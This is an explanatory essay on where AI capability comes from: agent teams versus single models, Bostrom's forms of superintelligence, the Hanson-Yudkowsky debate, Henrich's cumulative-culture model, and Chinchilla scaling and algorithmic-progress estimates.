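# Single models, accumulated knowledge and groups of agents as sources of AI capability

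## What is the difference between individual and collective capability?

The capability of an AI system is the range of tasks it can complete and how well it completes them. Individual capability is what one running copy of a model can do. Collective capability is what a group of copies can do by dividing a task, checking one another's work or sharing what they find, just as a laboratory can finish projects that none of its members could finish alone. The difference matters for forecasts because the two grow in different ways. A company has to research and train a better model, but to run more copies of a model it already has, it needs only to add computers or move existing ones from other work. If extra copies could substitute for better models, AI capability could rise about as fast as companies could obtain or reassign computers.

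### Models, agents and teams

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Compute is the amount of calculation used. Training compute goes into producing the weights, and running compute goes into each answer the model gives afterwards. In most current systems, the weights stay fixed once training ends.

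An instance is one running copy of a model. Instances of the same model have the same weights but can reach different answers because they read different text. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, lists copying among the main advantages of digital over biological intelligence. A program can be duplicated along with its memory, including what it has learned on the job, whereas a second human expert takes years to train. The operator can also pause or restart the copies at will.

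An agent is a model running in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) describes the loop. The model reads the history of the task so far and picks an action, the environment returns a result, and the software adds both to the history before the next round. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so when the history outgrows the window, some of it drops out. An agent that criticises and redoes its own work is still a single agent by this definition, because one instance of the model does all the work in sequence.

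An agent team is any group of agents working on one task. In the simplest arrangement, the agents work without contact and a final step collects their answers. In the version Kim and colleagues tested, that step joins the answers without comparing them. A team can instead have a leader that splits up the task, assigns the parts to workers, and checks and combines what they return. Or the agents can be peers that message each other directly over several rounds until they settle on an answer.

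All three arrangements are in commercial use, sometimes mixed. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, a guide to its programming tool Claude Code, covers separate sessions that report only to the user, "subagents" that report to the agent that started them, and teams whose members message each other. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, such a team also has a leader and a shared list from which an agent claims its next job when it finishes the last. Team members can run different models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes a team in which Claude Fable 5 plans and copies of the cheaper Sonnet 5 carry out the work. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, this team achieved 96 percent of Fable 5's solo performance at 46 percent of the cost, so it saved money without adding capability.

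When a task is split among agents, they have to condense what each knows into messages, which loses detail, whereas a single agent keeps everything it has seen in one history. Kim and colleagues give a small example from PlanCraft, a test based on the video game Minecraft, in which the task is to craft a diorite wall. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. A leader with three workers tells one to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and the third to do the crafting. But looking up the recipe takes no time and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third job is necessary, and the messages use up tokens that the team needs for the task. Anthropic similarly advises its customers that teams use significantly more tokens than one session, and that a single session or subagents suit sequential work better.

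### Four ways to become more capable

Mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo*, a team of 1,000 agents running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took about 30 hours, with minimal human help, to rewrite the proof in a language that a computer can check line by line. At least four things could make such a job easier.

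One source of AI capability is a stronger model. More training compute, better data or better algorithms make every instance of a model more likely to get each step right, and perhaps able to find an idea that a weaker model would miss however many times it tried.

Longer thinking uses more compute to run a single instance without changing the model's weights. The instance can try an approach, detect that it fails, and go back. The newsletter Understanding AI traces this method, called inference scaling or test-time scaling, to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason for thousands of tokens before answering.

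Inherited knowledge is another source of capability. The agents' task did not include discovering a proof of Fermat's theorem, since a human proof already existed. Genewein and colleagues define this source broadly, counting any data that someone can reuse to save thinking later, including proofs, software and an agent's own notes. An instance can acquire this knowledge through training or from text it reads while working.

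Finally, a company can run more agents. A long proof contains many intermediate results, and different agents can work on different ones. Several agents can also try different approaches to the same difficult step.

These four sources of capability overlap. Longer thinking and more agents both use additional compute when the model runs, and accumulated knowledge makes the next model stronger when it is used in training. The Fermat run drew on all four, so its success alone doesn't show how much the thousand agents contributed.

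### Bostrom's three forms, and the organisation as a yardstick

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large group of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", as Pablo and Leo put it in *Quality superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Similarly, humans not only think faster than chimpanzees but can also do tasks that chimpanzees cannot do at all.

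Each form suits different tasks, which Bostrom calls having a different direct reach. He thought their indirect reach was the same, because any one could eventually bring about the others. A collective does best on tasks that split into parts its members can do in parallel. Its owner can improve it by adding members or organising them better.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, argues that the collective form is the least advantageous. It needs a divisible task, it has higher communication overhead, and no part of it runs as fast as a comparable speed superintelligence. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. A fast mind with equal resources should therefore do at least as well as a collective at any task. One objection is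 that groups combine people with different knowledge and habits of thought, but the guide answers that one fast mind could take different approaches at different times. That seems right in principle, though it assumes the mind can set aside its own habits. The objection is weaker anyway when the group's members are copies of one model.

Bostrom also changed his mind about whether a group can count as a superintelligence. In an earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he excluded companies and the scientific community, arguing that they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. For example, you cannot have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 he treated collective superintelligence as a category of its own.

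Genewein and colleagues go further and use the organisation as the benchmark for superintelligence. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, has to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and a machine that reliably does better in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the technology to 2010 so that the experts can't build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. With such a high bar, they don't have to say where an individual ends and a collective begins, since under their definition a single ASI may consist of millions of instances.

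They see four routes from AGI to ASI:

- developers continue to scale up compute, models and data;
- researchers find new algorithms that depart from the current way of building AI;
- many agents form groups with abilities that none of the members has;
- AI systems speed up AI research, and the better systems that result speed it up again.

AI could advance by several routes at once, and progress on one could boost progress on another. The first two routes mostly concern stronger models, and the third is the most directly collective. Genewein and colleagues include inherited knowledge in the fourth, as a machine counterpart to human cultural evolution.

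Genewein and colleagues base their optimism about the collective route on an analogy with human institutions and on one difference from them. Human organisations need layers of management because people communicate slowly, whereas an AI chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee. However, larger groups need more coordination, and much of the intelligence of human groups comes from members who specialise. Copies of one model differ mainly in the instructions and text in their context. Genewein and colleagues think that today's teams of agents often gain from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation, and they leave open how far a group of near-identical agents can become cleverer than its members.

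### Kinds of diminishing returns

Whichever source a company invests in, it matters how much capability each addition brings. The futurist Ramez Naam ranks the possible gains in a 2026 essay that is sceptical of what large numbers of agents can achieve.

With linear returns, twice the input gives twice the output, as when agents work through a pile of unrelated jobs. With a power law, output grows as the input raised to some exponent *a*. Multiplying the input by *k* then multiplies the output by *k* to the power *a*, so doubling the output takes 2^(1/*a*) times the input. When the exponent is below 1, the cost of a doubling climbs steeply:

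| Exponent | Input needed to double output | Output from 1,000 times the input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 2 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | about 32 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | about 4 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | about 2 times |

Economists who study how far extra workers speed up a job write this exponent as λ, the parallelization exponent.

Logarithmic returns diminish even faster. Multiplying the input by a given factor always adds the same amount to the output. Suppose that every tenfold increase in agents adds five points to a test score. Going from one agent to ten takes nine more agents, while the same gain takes 9,000 more when starting from 1,000. Naam ranks sub-logarithmic returns lower still, because each successive tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and the curve may flatten out completely.

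Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic or weaker returns in solving harder problems, and to much better returns in speed. But the shape of a curve depends on what is measured. A test score cannot pass 100 percent, so it levels off near the top however good the team is, while the number of jobs finished per day has no such ceiling. The same team's returns could look close to linear in jobs per day and logarithmic in test scores.

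### Getting there sooner, or getting there at all

A team that beats one agent may have reached a result that the single agent would also have reached, given longer, or one that it never would have reached. If all thousand agents in the Fermat run worked for the full 30 hours, they put in 30,000 agent-hours, or about three years and five months of continuous work for one agent. The team saved time if one agent could have finished in that period, but it extended what the model could achieve if a lone agent would have gone wrong in the second month and never recovered.

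Testing whether a larger group of agents is more capable or just faster requires comparing it with a smaller group that gets more time. Understanding AI describes such a comparison from Anthropic's own report on its model Claude Opus 5.5. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer, which suggests that the extra agents added speed. OpenAI has no such comparison for its best-known result, the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem with about 10,000 agents, because runs of that size cost so much.

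However, a September 2026 paper from researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, which Understanding AI also describes, found that teams scored higher on certain tests even when single agents had plenty of time and resources. The single agent never finished one task that the team completed. One task is weak evidence for a general claim, but there is a plausible explanation. A single agent on a very long job eventually overflows its context window, while a team can spread the material over many windows.

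The distinction between speed and reach may matter less in practice, because speed sometimes leads to greater capability. Forecasters care most about the case of AI research. Agents that run experiments on how to improve AI don't get smarter themselves, but their work may make the next model smarter. More agents could produce that model sooner, though they would still have to wait for the experiments to finish.

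## Did humans become capable through better brains or through accumulated culture?

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about six million years ago, which is recent by the standards of evolution. Since then, only humans have built cities and computers. Human brains are roughly three times the size of other great apes' brains, so one explanation is that humans became better thinkers. Another is that humans became so good at learning from each other that knowledge accumulated over generations, until people could use ideas that nobody could have worked out alone. Researchers call this cumulative culture.

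People who forecast AI care about this history because it is the clearest example of one kind of mind overtaking all others. If humans became capable mainly through better brains, a modest improvement in an AI's design might bring a large and sudden gain in ability. If they did so mainly through accumulated culture, a clever system working alone should achieve less, and progress should come from many people and machines adding to shared knowledge.

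### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the chimpanzee

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects both exchanges. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself so fast that it goes from knowing almost nothing to overtaking the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks. Both expected machines to do most of the world's thinking eventually, but they disagreed about whether one project could get there far ahead of everyone else.

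Chimpanzees were central to Yudkowsky's case. They share about 95 percent of our DNA, and their brains have almost exactly the same areas as ours, though some of ours are larger. He argued that five million years is too short for evolution to build much complex new machinery, so a small change in design must have made an enormous difference in ability. He compared this to dialling a phone number, where getting 90 percent of the digits right doesn't reach 90 percent of the person. Chimpanzees have skills that we lack, such as fishing for ants with a branch, but they don't outperform us in any branch of science by knowing more about it.

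In one of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky guessed at how small changes could add up so quickly. An ape that gets better at modelling other minds may also get better at modelling its own, which could make language possible. Language leads to politics, where apes that can outwit their rivals do better, so evolution selects for more cleverness. Fossils can't confirm the order of these steps. He argued that each step made the next more likely, so evolution could work at a constant rate and still produce what looks like a jump. He gave culture a large part in what came later. Farming led to trade, trade led to debt records, and debt records led to writing, while food surpluses let some people spend their lives on one subject.

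Hanson distinguished a mind's architecture, or general design, from its content, or all the particular things it knows and can do. He thought content mattered far more. New York is powerful because so many people there do so many specific things, and few of them would move to a better-planned city in the desert. Similarly, Hanson thought that if someone improved the brains of a few humans and left them in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them, because we would have everything people have learned since language began.

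In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that the first humans differed from chimpanzees in being able to accumulate insights through culture. He explains the suddenness of the change by a threshold. A little culture, such as chimpanzees have, brings only minor benefits, and the large gains come once there is enough culture to support more. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wider travels gave people more use for it.

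Hanson also argued that humans left every other species so far behind because chimpanzees couldn't copy them. Later pioneers had smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. By his account, farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through locals copying them and interbreeding with them. He expected ideas to leak between AI projects too. He warned against betting on a lone team, citing Douglas Engelbart, who planned to use computer tools to build better ones. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson thought that even a preview of modern software would hardly have helped the team, because good tools take thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

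Yudkowsky pointed out in 2011 that Hanson has trouble explaining why chimpanzees that grow up among people don't become scientists. Hanson answered that most animals can't be domesticated, and that chimpanzees could do many human jobs if they were willing to take orders. That may be true of simple jobs, but unwillingness to take orders seems unlikely to be the only reason chimpanzees can't do physics. In another post, *Whence Better Brains?*, Hanson wrote that an article on the physics of brains had persuaded him that raw brain hardware mattered more in human history than he had thought.

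The difficulty for Yudkowsky is that the small change in brain design may have been the one that let culture accumulate. If so, it could have such a large effect only once, because a second change, in a species that already had culture, might only make culture accumulate a bit faster. Hanson kept asking how many more such changes remained to be found, and Yudkowsky replied that an AI project would need just one or two. Neither had much evidence on this. The audience at their 2011 debate moved slightly towards Hanson, from 45–40 against him to 33–32 in his favour, though he noted that contrarians usually win such votes.

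### How culture accumulates

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich developed the cultural explanation in much more detail. In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, he argues that without inherited knowledge, individual humans would not be much more intelligent than other apes.

In Henrich's theory, young people learn most skills by watching others instead of inventing everything again, and they tend to copy successful people. Most copies are a little worse than the original, but occasionally a learner does better than the expert, and the next generation can copy that learner instead. Larger groups and groups in regular contact with their neighbours produce more of these lucky learners. Over many generations, genes adapt as well. Once there is a lot of useful knowledge to learn, people with bigger brains and better social skills can absorb more of it and leave more children. Their descendants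 can maintain even more knowledge, which strengthens the selection further. Human brains did improve, on this account, and culture was a large part of the reason.

Henrich put the part about population size into a mathematical model in 2004. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), give a version in which learners copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their own parents otherwise:

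Δz = p[−α + β(ε + ln N)]

Here, Δz is the change in the average level of a skill from one generation to the next, and N is the number of people learners can copy from. The average learner falls short of the expert by an amount that depends on α, and β measures how widely learners vary. The constant ε is about 0.58.

The skill improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − ε). This takes about 620 people when α is seven times β, and about 1,670 for a harder skill with α eight times β. A population that shrinks from 2,000 to 1,000 would keep improving at the first skill while slowly losing the second. The model has logarithmic returns to population, but since Δz is a rate of improvement, even a small increase in it can make a large difference after enough generations.

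### Toddlers against apes

If Henrich is right, young children should be much better than apes at learning from others, but not much better at other kinds of thinking. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each took the same 16 tasks, which lasted three to five hours in total. The physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the right tool, were about space, quantities and causes. The social tasks tested communication, learning from a demonstration, and understanding what someone else sees or intends.

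| Trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored about twice as high on social ones. The gap was by far the widest in learning from a demonstration, which is the first step in Henrich's mechanism. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special social skills for taking part in culture, and that these skills help children learn other skills.

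The equal scores on the physical tasks may hide differences between species, because participants could get some answers right by guessing in 90 percent of those tasks, against a third of the social ones. The children also beat the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about causes. For example, when they had to use a noise to work out where a reward was, the children were correct 85 percent of the time and the chimpanzees 61 percent. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human ability might be a general grasp of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to Yudkowsky's view.

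Age also complicates the comparison, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. A child who equals a chimpanzee at two and a half may have a much better brain for physical reasoning by fifteen, with or without culture. The ability to learn from a demonstration is also itself a feature of the brain. The result is consistent with both Yudkowsky's claim that a change in design came first and Hanson's claim that the change worked by letting people accumulate knowledge.

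### Do larger populations have better tools?

Whether large populations accumulate more knowledge than small ones is a separate question, and closer to that of what more AI agents would add. Islands are a good place to study it because the sea keeps populations apart, whereas groups on a continent often share ideas in ways that are hard to measure. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact and found that those with small populations had less complex tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern among 40 farming and herding groups, where larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones.

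Henrich built his model to explain Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia 12,000 to 10,000 years ago, and archaeologists had inferred that the islanders' technology then slowly became simpler. Henrich proposed that the Tasmanians had lost contact with most of the people they could learn from, so the best learners in each generation were a little less skilled than the experts before them.

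*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects this account of Tasmania. Bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have given up, probably about 4,000 years ago. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Yet the Tasmanians kept making things that are harder to produce, including woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters. If they had too few people to keep up difficult skills, they should have lost the canoes before the bone points.

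Vaesen and colleagues also object that the model assumes learners can find and copy the best person, while several studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents. If everyone copies only their parents, or whatever most people do, the link between population and skill disappears. People who lose a gifted teacher can also practise more, or they may keep using their nets and catch 90 fish a day instead of 100.

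Finally, Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as a risky environment. Only two supported the population theory, one of them Kline and Boyd's, and neither accounted for specialisation. Larger societies have more specialists, such as blacksmiths, who can master harder skills because they have fewer other skills to practise.

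Henrich and colleagues replied in the same journal. They argue that children learn from their parents first and then from anyone who is clearly better, as Aka foragers in central Africa do from great hunters. In the formula, even a small *p* is enough for culture to accumulate, and changing *p* affects the speed but not the population threshold. They also say that the negative studies measured the wrong thing. The N in the model is the number of people who share information, which a census of one village doesn't measure if the village trades ideas with many others. They didn't defend the Tasmanian case, leaving it for a separate paper and arguing that little depends on one case. Vaesen and colleagues published the final response in that issue, *Reply to Henrich et al.* (2016), subtitled "the Tasmanian effect and other red herrings".

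The critics seem right about Tasmania, where the evidence of decline is so weak that there may have been no decline to explain. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. Henrich's point about contact between groups is reasonable, but his side can also use it to discount any negative result from a place where nobody measured contact. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that among hunter-gatherers, environmental risk predicts the complexity of tools better than population density does. The population effect is clearer among farmers and herders, who may have more specialists.

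Laboratory experiments have not settled the question either. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger or better-connected groups built up more skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), people made paper planes after seeing those of the previous generation of participants. The planes flew further over the generations when each person saw one earlier maker's work. They did not improve when each person saw the work of two or four, although the larger groups had better planes available to copy. The extra examples may have overloaded people's working memory. If so, more contributors help only when learners can find the best work and take it in.

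The dispute is about whether adding people reliably speeds up cumulative culture, and by how much. It casts little doubt on cumulative culture itself. Nobody involved thinks that a lone human could have invented the bark canoe, the written alphabet and the steam engine.

### Collective intelligence and collective stupidity

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, take the social view further than Hanson or Henrich. They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation, not from better individual brains. In their account, primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language then let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to rediscover it all, and writing, law and bureaucracy moved social intelligence into institutions. They say that a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts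 without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, and that the system was more intelligent than the scribe.

Evans and colleagues, two of whom work at both Google and universities, expect AI to continue this sequence. They describe language models as the product of accumulated human conversation, and they think more powerful AI will come from building richer societies of people and agents, with their own roles, rules and courts. They also describe a society inside single models. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 do better on hard problems because they write out something like a debate between different points of view, though nobody trained them to do this.

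But their first example counts against the claim about brains. The evidence that primate intelligence grew with group size is largely a correlation between group size and the size of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. Living in groups may have caused the neocortex to grow, but that is still a change in the brain. The debates inside reasoning models are also weak evidence for societies of agents, since a single instance writes all the parts. They could equally show that one model can get some of the benefits of a group by thinking for longer.

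The network scientist Petter Holme made a different objection in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a friendly reply to Evans and his colleagues. He argues that groups have mechanisms that make them stupider as well as cleverer. Science produces less and less for the money spent on it, which suggests to Holme that collective intelligence doesn't really scale. He wonders whether the two kinds of mechanism might now be in balance. In that case, past collective intelligence would have produced the knowledge that AI learns from, but neither people nor agents could get much further.

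Holme offers this as only one possible story. It seems too pessimistic as a description of the present, since science still makes discoveries even if each one takes more resources. But it exposes a gap in Evans and colleagues' argument. Even if every past leap in intelligence was social, most new ways of organising people may have brought no leap, and a history of the successes would leave those out. Holme himself advises against arguing from analogies with human society, though he admits that he has just done so.

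### What carries over to AI

The first problem with the analogy is that the earliest humans had almost no culture to inherit, while a language model absorbs a large part of recorded human knowledge in training. The step from no cumulative culture to some has already happened. An AI that is slightly better than people at building on knowledge could therefore join an existing civilisation and would have less reason to found its own. This favours Hanson's expectation that progress will be spread across many contributors.

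However, it also weakens his argument that content gives incumbents a lasting advantage. In 2011 he said that an AI in a basement would be far behind unless it could somehow inherit what is in our heads. Yudkowsky replied that it could read the internet. If every AI project can start from roughly the same content, one project's lead over another must come from something else, perhaps a better design, more compute or private data.

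Many of the limits that made culture necessary for humans are also weaker for machines. People age and die, so each generation has to teach the next, and the skull limits the size of the brain. A model doesn't age, and its developers can make it larger and much faster. Yudkowsky calculated that a mind running a million times faster than ours would live through a subjective year in 31 seconds. A single AI could then do work that took humans many generations, at least where the work requires only thinking. Hanson thought innovation depended more on having good ideas and trying them out in the right places, and faster thinking does less to speed up those trials.

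Exact copying changes Henrich's model the most. A copy of an AI system's weights has every skill of the original, so α is zero. Learners also no longer vary, so β is zero too, and the formula gives no change in skill. No skill is lost, however small the population, but none improves, because in the model improvements come from the same variation in learning as losses. Copying can preserve and spread what an AI system knows, but anything new has to come from what the copies do afterwards or from further training.

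Copying does greatly reduce the resources needed for education, as the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out about computer emulations of human brains in a guest post for the 2008 debate, but a million copies of one graduate have all learned the same things. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) shows that the effective size of a human population can be much smaller than its headcount when many people learn from one source, and copies of a single model are the extreme case.

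The copies have more difficulty sharing what they learn on the job. If they pass it on in messages and notes, some of it gets lost, as it does between human teachers and learners. Too many notes could also overfill their context windows, just as too many examples may have overwhelmed the makers of paper planes. Experiments with groups of agents are a better guide here than the history of Tasmania because they can test these problems directly.

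Hanson's question about who can copy whom also remains open. He conceded in 2011 that brain emulation could give one project a sudden lead, because an almost correct emulation doesn't work at all, while the first working one has everything its human original knew. If computers were cheap by then, its owner could run many fast copies at once, though he thought this relatively unlikely. The owner of a trained AI model can also copy it perfectly, while a rival without the weights has to imitate it from outside. Whether rivals end up like the chimpanzees or like the farmers' neighbours depends on how well companies keep their secrets and how quickly others can rediscover them.

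## How much of language models' progress came from size and how much from accumulated knowledge?

A language model's size is loosely comparable to the size of a brain, and its training text to a culture. Researchers can't rerun human evolution to separate the effects of brain size and culture, but they can train a small model on a lot of text and a large model on a little, and compare them. These experiments show that language models needed both size and text to improve. It is harder to determine how much each contributed, partly because most studies measure the contributions of compute and better methods instead, and inherited knowledge contributes to both.

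### The Chinchilla formula

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. They track its errors with the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model with a loss of 2 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

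In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in its size. They advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers therefore built very large models without adding much text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

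Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this advice by training over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarised the results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training on limited text. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can increase N only by reducing D.

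Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and over four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects.

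Later work corrected the constants published in 2022, although some researchers still use the originals. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original graphs and fitted the formula again. The first fit was wrong because the fitting program averaged errors that it should have added up, which made it stop too early. Rounding in the published paper made the constants even less accurate.

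| Constants | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Corrected (2024) | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

With the corrected constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.974. Suppose that DeepMind had made the model ten times larger and kept the text the same. The size term would fall from 0.0815 to 0.0366, and the text term would not change at all. With ten times the text and the same model, the text term would fall from 0.0752 to 0.0324 instead. Either change takes ten times the compute, and so does multiplying both by about 3.2:

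| Predicted loss | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla as trained | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the parameters | 1.875 | 1.929 |
| Ten times the text | 1.852 | 1.931 |
| About 3.2 times both | 1.854 | 1.921 |

The correction changes the estimated contributions of size and knowledge. Under the original constants, extra text reduced the loss about one and a half times as much as extra parameters did. Under the corrected constants, the two reduce it by nearly the same amount, and a balanced increase in both reduces it more than either alone. The correction also removed a contradiction, since the original constants implied an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had 20. The corrected constants imply about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio hardly changes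 with the compute budget because α and β are nearly equal.

That ratio minimises the loss for a given training budget, but developers also have to pay to run the model afterwards. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many of them train a smaller model on far more text than the ratio implies, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula also becomes less accurate the further a model's compute exceeds that of the models used to fit it. *Skaling* (2026) keeps Chinchilla's exponents but lets the effects of model size and amount of text interact, as they did in Kaplan's formula. On the most distant predictions, the new formula had about a sixth of the old one's error when both were fitted to only part of one set of runs, but the two did about equally well when fitted to the full set.

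### Where inherited knowledge enters

Accumulated knowledge enters the scaling formula most obviously through D, the amount of training text. D counts tokens regardless of their content, but a trillion random characters would teach a model nothing useful. Ordinary text contains the results of work that people did and wrote down, and a model that learns to predict it picks up some of those results. When a developer doubles both the size of a model and the amount of text, compute rises fourfold, and half of that rise (on a log scale) comes from the additional text. Part of the progress that a study attributes to compute is therefore due to accumulated knowledge.

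Developers also pay people to produce knowledge that the web lacks. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge describes doctors and people with PhDs writing difficult questions along with the reasoning that leads to the answers. Companies also build close copies of popular websites so that models can practise tasks on them through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to success. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge compares all this to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote down experts' rules by hand.

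Millidge's best example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training method as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to data, though he admits that he is arguing from experience and hasn't measured it. Some of the gain also comes from developers choosing data that resembles the tests. He suspects that Llama 2 is still better at answering questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

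A model can also inherit from another model through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" that is usually larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation is closer to Henrich's picture of cultural learning than exact copying is, because the student usually loses some of the teacher's capabilities but can differ from it in design. A rival without access to a model's weights can also use distillation to imitate it.

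Distillation makes progress difficult to measure. If we count only the compute used to train the student model, training appears to have become over thirty times more efficient, but most of the work was done earlier with someone else's compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) excludes distilled models from its estimates for this reason.

Finally, researchers inherit methods from other researchers. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model with openly available code, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests how this 600-fold saving might break down: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code that uses the chips better, and 8 from better data. These are rough guesses that multiply to the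 right total. If they are about right, the last three factors, which come from what people learned after 2019, together made training 100 times cheaper. But the comparison holds performance fixed, so it doesn't measure what larger models do better.

### Attempts to divide the credit

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) give the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the test losses of 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token became more effective every year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That adds up to a roughly 22,000-fold reduction from 2014 to 2023, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold.

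To divide the improvement, Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory. It adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one helps. They credited compute with 60 to 95 percent of the gains and algorithms with 5 to 40 percent. Their more detailed results separate size from text:

| Share of improvement | Larger model | More text | Better use of parameters | Better use of text |
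|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| 2016 LSTM to 2018 Transformer | 79.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| 2018 Transformer to GPT-2 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% |

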